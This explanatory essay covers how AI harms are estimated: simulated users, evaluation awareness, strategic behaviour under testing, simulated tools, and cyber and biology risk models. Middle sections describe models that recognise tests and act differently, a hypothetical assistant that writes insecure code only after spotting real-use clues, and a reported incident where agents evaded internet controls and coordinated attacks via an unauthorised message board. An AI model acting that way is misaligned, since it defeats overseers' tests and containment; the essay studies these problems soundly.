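The main evidence for this comes from Dou and colleagues, who collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for maths tutoring or for writing documents, then rated them. For each conversation, they had GPT-4o extract a profile of the user, such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback, and play that user. They grouped the conversations by model and by difficulty or type of document, then compared the group rankings from the simulation with those from real people. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical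 and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. Without profiles, it was 0.61 and 0.55. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than five dollars for a real one.

This is good evidence that simulated users can help compare very different models on these two tasks. It is weaker evidence for comparing similar models. In document writing, people rated seven of the nine models about equally, so much of the agreement between simulated and real users may reflect only that the other two were worse. The profiles also came from the users' own conversations, so the simulation already contained field data on the people it was predicting. A company with a new product would not have that data yet.

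Neither customer-service study tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each had people use only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

Simulated users can also reveal gross errors. If an agent deletes the wrong order while serving a patient simulated customer who explains everything clearly, its developer has found a real fault with little effort. But the failure rate with such easy customers is not a reliable lower bound on the rate with real ones. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, people sometimes succeeded on tasks where the simulated customer had failed every time.

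*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that it is hard to measure whether a simulated user sounds human, so testers may struggle to pick a trustworthy simulator that way. The study compared simulated users with real ones in 795 conversations from four public collections. Some simulators that a judge model rated as convincing still differed from people in how varied their vocabulary was, and the scores depended on which model was the judge.

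Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, suggest using simulated users where testing on people would be wrong, such as in studies of how young people interact with AI or how users become emotionally attached to it. They add that researchers still need to learn how to represent diverse users, since simulations tend to portray marginalised groups as more uniform than they are. Simulations may therefore be hardest to check in the cases where the ethical reasons for using them are strongest.

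### Harms that build up over months

All these comparisons covered single conversations, but some harms build up over many. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply could pass a safety test while the student gradually comes to depend on the companion for decisions and emotional support.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. How sad people felt when their conversations ended, measured weekly, rose by about two percentage points a week on average. It rose faster with relationship-seeking versions, even as people found the conversations less appealing. A test of only the first session would have measured appeal near its highest and attachment near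 its lowest. The paper notes that growing attachment is not necessarily harmful, since it is also normal in healthy human relationships.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) describes a four-week randomised study of 981 people. Chatbots that spoke aloud at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but these advantages shrank among heavy users. People who used any version more each day also tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Because people chose how much to use the chatbots, heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both.

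A language model could play the same user every day for a simulated year, but it can't neglect friends or lose sleep as a real user might. Testers would have to specify how the user's attachment to the system grows, which is what they want to find out, or let the model improvise from whatever descriptions of such relationships are in its training data. Checking the result would require observing real people for a year.

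Few such observations exist. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared three weeks of using the chatbot Replika with an activity without AI, notes that earlier studies of this kind lasted three to five weeks. Users' own accounts can cover longer periods. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions, 9.5% of posts described emotional dependency or addiction and 71.0% mentioned no harm. These figures are shares of posts in a community that people chose to join, so they do not show how common dependency is among users in general. The posts do show that dependency occurs, and some describe harm that a test of single conversations could not include, such as grief after permanently losing a companion.

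## Systems that detect the test or act outside it

Hand-written tests, replays and simulated users all run the real system. Trusting its outputs means assuming that the system behaves in the test as it would in real use, and that the test has no effect on the outside world. Either assumption can be false for a capable language model or agent.

A system doesn't need to be intelligent to behave differently during a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. People designed that software to do this, but the same pattern can also arise by accident. In another example from the paper, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking the rate during certain test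 episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except the tests.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is in a test. A model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, mention a test unprompted in its reasoning, or act differently because of the test. Awareness biases an estimate of harm only if the model acts differently, but recognition and mentions are easier to measure.

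Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations and agent runs to a separate copy of the model, the detector, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning. One searched for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another searched for any reasoning about the oversight process, which the researchers call metagaming.

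| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Detector says it is a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says it is a test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The researchers also replayed GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

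Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives dangerous replies only in conversations that this detector would label as real. The detector would label at most 1.1% of traditional test runs as real, compared with 94.6% of real conversations, so the tests would underestimate the rate of dangerous replies by a factor of at least 86. In a replay, the detector would label at most 14% of conversations as tests, so the estimate would be at most about 9% too low.

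Real models are unlikely to be this extreme. The detector answered a direct question after reading the whole conversation, so its success doesn't show that GPT-5.2 notices tests while working on something else. Replaying a model on its own conversations is also the easiest case, since a new model might find clues in replies that an older model wrote. The one relevant forecast is reassuring, though, because replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations predicted 2.7 mentions of being in a test per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 2.2.

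A model can also represent the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models using linear probes, which score a prompt by how far the model's activations point in a particular direction. They compared real conversations from WildChat with questions from a test of honesty. In every model, the probe at the best layer gave a random test question a more test-like score than a random real prompt more than 70% of the time. But when the models answered the test questions, a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the replies. The probe's scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

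The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, so the probes may partly detect those differences. Even so, if a model does not mention being tested, testers cannot conclude that it has not recognised the test. The problem may grow with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal distinction became clearer with size.

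Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of the most advanced models because the model's output so often mentioned being in a test that the results would have been unreliable.

More realistic tests might help, depending on which part is realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. The models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing names and dates to a task that nobody would give an agent may therefore help little.

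### Acting differently because of a test

The clearest evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from models that researchers trained to behave this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model with a marker behaviour that depends on whether it seems to be in a test. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to near zero.

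In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7.0% for one model and 65.3% for another.

So a model can act on signs of a test without mentioning them, and monitors that read its reasoning would miss this. But these experiments don't show how often ordinary models do this.

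For ordinary models, much of the evidence comes from activation steering, the technique that Angell and colleagues used to make a model less safe. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with things like fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several open models towards and away from awareness of being tested, and found that this significantly affected their safety, in ways that differed between models.

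The dispute is about what such steering changes. The direction researchers add or remove may represent more than awareness. If it also contains part of what makes the model refuse harmful requests, removing it will reduce refusals even if awareness has no effect on them.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate a model's mentions of being tested from its refusals. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their usual level for reasoning that didn't mention a test. The share of runs that mentioned a test, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across several models and sets of questions, fell to at most 1.4%.

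In one of these models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the loss of test mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Refusals fell even in runs that would not have mentioned a test. When the researchers repeated the intervention without changing the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the drop disappeared. Attributing the whole drop to awareness would therefore have overstated its effect in this model by roughly a factor of two, or more if the other half also has another cause.

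Researchers also disagree about why a model would behave better in a test. It might be hiding bad behaviour to pass (scheming), or it might be giving its testers what they seem to want (sycophancy). *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. The explanation matters for predicting what a more capable model might do, but either kind of behaviour would make the company's forecast of injuries too low.

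Awareness can also make the estimate too high. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. This is a correlation, and the requests may have differed between the two cases. But if the reasoning does affect compliance, a test could make a model look more dangerous than it is, so the company could not correct for awareness by raising every estimate.

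### Why more tests may not help

The rule of three assumes that a system has the same chance of failing in a test as in real use. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to show what happens when those chances can differ.

In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it finds no security holes in the tests. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, meaning it always tries to write secure code, or misaligned, meaning it prefers to write code with security holes once in use. The assistant only has to behave as if it were choosing the best strategy, as the Volkswagen software did, and it can do so without real desires.

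First suppose a misaligned assistant is not strategic and writes insecure code 1% of the time, in tests and in use. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is strong evidence that the assistant is aligned.

Now suppose the assistant is strategic but cannot tell tests from real use. It has to choose a single probability p of writing insecure code. If it gains nothing from secure code or from staying unreleased, its best choice maximises the chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it will write after release:

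(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The maximum is at p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and writes about ten insecure programs if released. With 10,000 tests, the best p would be about a tenth as large, and the assistant would still have a 37% chance of passing but would write only about one insecure program if released.

If the assistant can always recognise a test, it writes secure code in every test and insecure code in every real use. Because it is certain to pass, a company that started with even odds that the assistant was unsafe will still have even odds after a million clean tests.

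A less obvious case is an assistant that can only sometimes tell that it is in real use. Suppose 1% of real uses contain a clue that never appears in a test, such as a payment that has really gone through. If the assistant writes insecure code whenever it sees the clue and secure code otherwise, it will pass every test and then write about 100 insecure programs in 10,000 real uses.

| A misaligned assistant that… | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Insecure programs if released after 1,000 tests | If released after 10,000 tests |
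|---|---|---|---|
| fails 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 100 | 100 |
| cannot recognise tests | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| sees a clue in 1% of real uses | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| always recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the clue appears in more than 1 in n + 1 real uses, the assistant's best strategy against n tests is to wait for it. With 1,000 tests, a clue that appears in 1 in 500 uses is enough. Running more tests makes it riskier for the assistant to act without waiting for the clue, so it has even more reason to wait. The company would do better to remove the clue from real use or add it to the tests.

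Kovařík and colleagues also consider harm that the evaluator cannot recognise, such as a security hole that looks like an honest mistake. A misaligned assistant can cause such harm during the tests and still pass, so making tests indistinguishable from real use would not be enough.

Results about a theoretical model of testing may not hold in reality. For instance, a company might conclude from the case in which the assistant cannot recognise tests that it can make the harm as small as it likes by running enough of them. That would be wrong if the assistant sometimes sees a clue that it is being tested, or can cause harm that the tests miss. The pessimistic results may not hold either, because they assume a system that pursues harm consistently and competently. The experiments on steering and refusal are not evidence that any current AI model does this.

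### Imitated tools and live ones

The second assumption, that a test has no effect on the world, is harder to satisfy for agents because they act through tools. Suppose the company lets its chat model send emails and wants to know how often the model will email the wrong person. If the test uses an imitation mail server that accepts every message, it won't show what the agent does when an address fails. If the test uses the real server, the agent may send a customer's medical details to a stranger.

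Williams and colleagues tried to make imitated tools more realistic. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original runs. The researchers replayed the runs with the newer GPT-5.5 as the agent, and had a copy of GPT-5.4 write the responses of its tools. They gave this simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that it could repeat the real response whenever the new agent made the same request;
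- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
- a database of past requests to tools and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services, so that it could look up what a request would probably have returned.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 assessed how realistic the results were. It read the beginning of a run and two continuations, one real and one with imitated tools, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

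This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that misbehaviour is as common in the simulation as in reality. The judge and the simulator were based on the same model, so the judge may have missed some of the simulator's errors. The researchers also improved the instructions for both over eight rounds, which partly tuned the simulator to avoid detection by this particular judge. Another judge might find differences that this one missed.

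Even a perfect judge can be a poor guide to rare events. Suppose one real run in 1,000 contains an unusual tool failure, and the agent deletes important files only after such a failure. If the simulator never produces the failure but is otherwise perfect, a judge that recognises every such run will still pick the simulated version as the real one 49.95% of the time, yet the estimated rate of deletions will be zero. This example is plausible because Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

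A convincing simulated response can also be wrong in a way that changes what the agent does. If a search of customer records would return 300 names and the simulator invents three plausible ones, the judge may notice nothing odd, yet an agent that makes mistakes only with long lists will look safer than it is. But an imitation with obvious flaws could still give the right rates of harm if the flaws don't affect the agent's behaviour.

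Comparing misbehavior rates is a better check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, it misbehaved about as often in each category as it had in the real ones. However, the original run helps the simulator most in this case, because the same model will often make the same requests. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when a new model takes a very different path. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but the paper does not compare them with how GPT-5.5 later behaved.

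### Tests that reach real systems

A test without live tools can still cause real harm if the agent escapes the test environment. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

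OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days.

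The incident is weak evidence of how often a released model would do the same, because the models were running with reduced safeguards, on tasks that called for hacking, and the main one was not a product. But it shows that a developer cannot assume a test will harm no one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside the test environment, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

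The risk of escape also limits how much testing a developer can justify. Suppose a developer wants to show that its agent escapes in fewer than one run in a million. By the rule of three, it needs 3 million runs without an escape. If the true rate is one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one escape in the first 100,000 runs. An escape would show the developer that the agent is less safe than it had hoped, but by then the agent would already have reached a real system.

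## From an output to harm in the world

Even a perfect forecast of the chat model's replies would leave h(x, y), the severity of their consequences, unknown. Suppose 1,000 replies next month will contain working code for breaking into a common type of web server. A student might run the code on a practice machine, while a criminal group might use it to lock a hospital's files. Even in the criminal group's case, the reply might add little harm if the group already had similar code or the hospital had already fixed the flaw.

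Risk models try to estimate such consequences step by step. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine of them for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe how they built these models and report the results.

### Building a risk model

The method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain in more general terms, has six steps:

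1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to be affected by AI. The nine that remained range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs.
2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.
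3. **Estimate each factor without AI.** This gives a baseline.
4. **Choose indicators of what an AI system can do.** SaferAI used scores on two hacking benchmarks.
5. **Estimate how each factor changes** when attackers have an AI system with a given score.
6. **Combine the estimates** by repeated random sampling.

The expected damage per year is the product of the four factors. The probability of success is itself a product, as in an event tree. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. SaferAI assumed that an attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds, and asked for the probability that each tactic succeeds given that the previous one did.

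The baseline shows how much judgement goes into a single factor. In one scenario, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. To estimate how many such groups exist, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that roughly 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups targeted businesses of this kind, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. This gave about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

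The team's sources disagreed about how common it was to both steal and encrypt data. Several reported data theft in more than 80% of ransomware cases, while another found a second form of extortion in only 40.9%. The team used 40.9% because it was the most directly usable figure. Using 90% would have given about 21 groups. The team's low estimate was one group, and its high estimate was 40.

For step 4, they used Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. Turning a score into something experts can use takes some improvisation. The best agent they knew of on BountyBench had solved five of 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in SaferAI's order of difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest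 tasks, although it had solved only two of them. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

No data connect a benchmark score to the number of attacks or the damage they do, so step 5 relied on experts. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts imagined AI systems that could solve progressively harder benchmark tasks. For each system, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed and revised their answers. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such sets of numbers from each expert.

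For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

The last step uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities connected by arrows, where each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows leading to it. Here the arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the factors. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get an estimate of annual damage. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the expected damage.

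### How errors multiply

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose the company wants to estimate the damage criminals will do with its chat model in a year. It multiplies five estimates: 400 criminal groups, 5% of which use the model, 50 attempts by each of those, a 1% chance of success per attempt, and a loss of $1 million per success. The product is $10 million, but each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3.

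If the five estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and the spread of a sum of five independent errors is √5 times that of one. The combined uncertainty is therefore a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all the errors move together, nothing cancels and the factor is 3⁵, or 243. For cases in between, where every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the exponent is √(5 + 20ρ).

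| Correlation between errors | Combined factor | Range around $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12 | $860,000 to $117 million |
| 0.2 | 27 | $370,000 to $270 million |
| 0.5 | 70 | $140,000 to $700 million |
| 1 (all move together) | 243 | $41,000 to $2.4 billion |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the combined factor.

Correlation also changes the expected damage. Damage can exceed the middle estimate of $10 million by far more than it can fall short of it, so the average is higher than the middle estimate. If the ranges have a 95% chance of containing the truth and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the same five best guesses give an expected damage of about $22 million when the errors are independent and about $510 million when they all move together.

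There are good reasons to expect correlation. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection, so an expert who overestimates the first ability is likely to overestimate the second. Errors can also offset each other. Suppose the company knew from police data that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with its model. If it overestimated the number of groups, it would underestimate the number of attempts per group, and the product would still be right.

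The size of the correlation is seldom known because measuring it would take many past estimates of the same factors, along with their true values. The number of correlations also grows quickly, and Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Each correlation would be another uncertain number, and they warn that including these numbers can defeat the purpose.

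SaferAI's method deals with part of the problem by drawing all the values in each run from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces consistently high damage estimates. But the method cannot detect an error that all nine experts share. If they all think competition puzzles are more like real attacks than they are, the damage estimate in every run will be too high.

### What the cyber models found

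Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with attackers who had full use of the best AI systems of October 2025. Expected damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose again when they assumed a system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

The largest estimated increase with the October 2025 systems was in invoice fraud by amateurs. The simulated experts explained that AI could already help write personal emails and gather information about their recipients. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate depends little on the benchmark scores.

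In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that current tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so at least part of the apparent reduction came from how a language model expresses uncertainty.

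Both human and simulated experts worked on the ransomware scenario with smaller businesses, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten between the two groups. If the simulated experts were also too cautious in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low.

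The human experts are not a reliable standard either. One of them estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Experts who know they disagree with their colleagues should arguably give wider ranges, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges varied from 0.08 to 0.8. The average of the human estimates of total risk was higher than the middle half of those estimates, so a minority of very high values largely determined it.

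The models also leave out new defences that potential victims might adopt and safeguards that stop criminals from using an AI system's full abilities. Both omissions make the estimates too high, but the models also omit some types of attack, which makes the total too low. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as judging which step of an attack defenders should try to block first.

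As with simulated users, comparisons can still be right despite large errors if the errors affect all the options similarly. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models may disagree widely about annual damage and still rank three defences in the same order. But the narrow ranges from the simulated experts lowered the estimates for some scenarios much more than for others, so a ranking of SaferAI's nine scenarios would be less trustworthy than a ranking of defences within one scenario.

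### A trial of one step in biology

Researchers can sometimes replace an expert's guess about one step in a risk model with a measurement. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to do this when nobody can check the whole model. In biology, the obvious step to test is whether good instructions lead to successful laboratory work. Language models had done well on written biology tests, which raised the concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous organisms. But a person with perfect instructions may still contaminate a sample or misjudge when a procedure has worked.

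Hong and colleagues reported a trial of this step in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks.

This is far from the large advantage the written tests had suggested. It resembles the result of the medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which language models did much better alone than people did with the models' help. The risk model depends on what a person can do with a language model's answers, and a written test measures only the answers.

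However, too few people succeeded in the trial to rule out that the models helped. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two rates, so the models could have cut the completion rate by four fifths or nearly tripled it. A later analysis of individual tasks, where successes were more common, estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

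Small advantages at each task could compound over a long sequence. If a novice had to complete five difficult tasks, and a language model made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all five would be 5.4 times as high. If the multiplier were instead 0.74, the low end of the range, the chance would fall to about a fifth of what it was without the model. The trial is therefore too small to show even whether the model helps or hinders novices, although it counts against the idea that mid-2025 models let most novices do this work.

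The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer models. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon, or some other way to use the model for large-scale harm. A trial with fixed tasks cannot test this, because the organisers decide in advance what the attackers will try.

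Even a precise trial result is only one input to an estimate of harm. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues mentions work in which Righetti and Halstead start from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and estimate how much this would raise the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. The estimate depends on how many people with the skill would want to use it, which no laboratory trial can measure.

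### Scenarios nobody listed

The total excludes harm from scenarios that nobody thought of. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore suggested reading many current risk models as lower bounds. They considered such models useful for comparing defences, but less suitable for showing that a risk is below some limit. However, the total may not be a lower bound if the estimates for the listed scenarios are too high, as some of SaferAI's may be.

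Methods that start from a baseline have trouble with entirely new attacks. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If no amateur has ever tried this, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Someone then has to supply an absolute number without historical data.

The listed scenarios also go out of date. Most risk models describe one route of attack against defenders who never adapt, but real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. Modellers could represent these responses, but Jackson and colleagues note that this adds many parameters. The alternative is to update the models often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

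Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for imagining new scenarios and attaching numbers to them. They were inspired by a US government terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the time of day, bomb size and wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers could work out a loss because they know which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

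For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story about a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to the estimates for events that have really happened, publish everything and write the next story. The total expected loss per year is

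Σ λ × ξ

where the sum runs over all observed and imagined types of event, λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss from each. If the underwriters expect an imagined failure of the power grid once in 200 years, at a cost of $20 billion, it adds $100 million a year.

An analyst who looks only at past events would leave out the imagined risk. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who informally accounts for a share π of that risk still underestimates the total by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 30%, the underestimate for the power grid is $70 million a year.

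This shortfall is relative to the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an estimated loss against a catastrophe that has not happened. Their model of this problem assumes that errors in the estimates average out to zero. If underwriters instead tend to exaggerate vivid stories, each new story adds to the exaggeration. The paper treats this kind of anxiety as a separate problem.

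Specifying an exact street corner also makes the loss from a bomb easier to estimate, but the probability of a bomb at that corner at 11:00 on a given Tuesday is practically zero. The estimate needs the frequency of similar attacks in any city, so someone has to decide which attacks count as similar. Testers face the same difficulty when they sort conversations into kinds. If two stories describe overlapping sets of events, adding their losses together will count some losses twice.

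Repeating the process helps analysts imagine more events, but the estimate always leaves out the events they haven't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many stories may become overconfident and underestimate how much they are still missing.

### Whether harm can be specified

The dispute over these methods is partly about whether anyone can say what the harm would be. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. For the most advanced AI, they argue, analysts cannot even list the relevant events, and without a list "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". They propose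 their routine as a way to reason about extreme events despite this problem, and do not claim to solve it.

Even harms that everyone recognizes must be measured in some unit. SaferAI counts economic damage in dollars, although Murray and colleagues note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths. If ransomware delays operations at a hospital, their measure includes the cost of restoring the computers but not the patients' suffering. Including that suffering would require putting a price on it, and cybersecurity experts have no special authority to do that.

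The modellers' main reply is that people can correct a rough number more easily than a vague word. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If damage stays level, anyone can see that the prediction was wrong and look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. They add that experts can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call ransomware a serious risk may discover that one expects ten groups and the other a hundred, and can then examine the evidence for each estimate.

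This argument works well for common harms such as ransomware, but even there the correction may be slow. Jackson and colleagues report that sources often differ widely on the damage from an incident, and that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, attacks made without it will also become harder to find for use as a baseline.

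Waiting for outcomes hardly helps us estimate how often rare catastrophes happen. If the power grid fails once in 200 years on average, there is a 95% chance of no failure in the next ten years. If the rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 61%. A decade without a failure would therefore be weak evidence for the lower rate.

Modellers can still test how much each estimate matters. Jackson and colleagues recommend varying the inputs over their plausible ranges, because an error matters little if the input barely affects the result. In the earlier example with five factors, the company could investigate misuse to find out how many criminal groups use its model. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether the answer could change the company's decision. No comparable investigation can show how often an unprecedented catastrophe would occur.

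## Signs that a simulation should not be trusted

Varying the inputs of a risk model shows how much the result depends on each one, but it cannot reveal a mistake in how the model combines them. Model discrepancy is the systematic difference between reality and a simulation with its best settings.

### A machine without friction

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave this difference its own term in the equation that connects a simulation to data:

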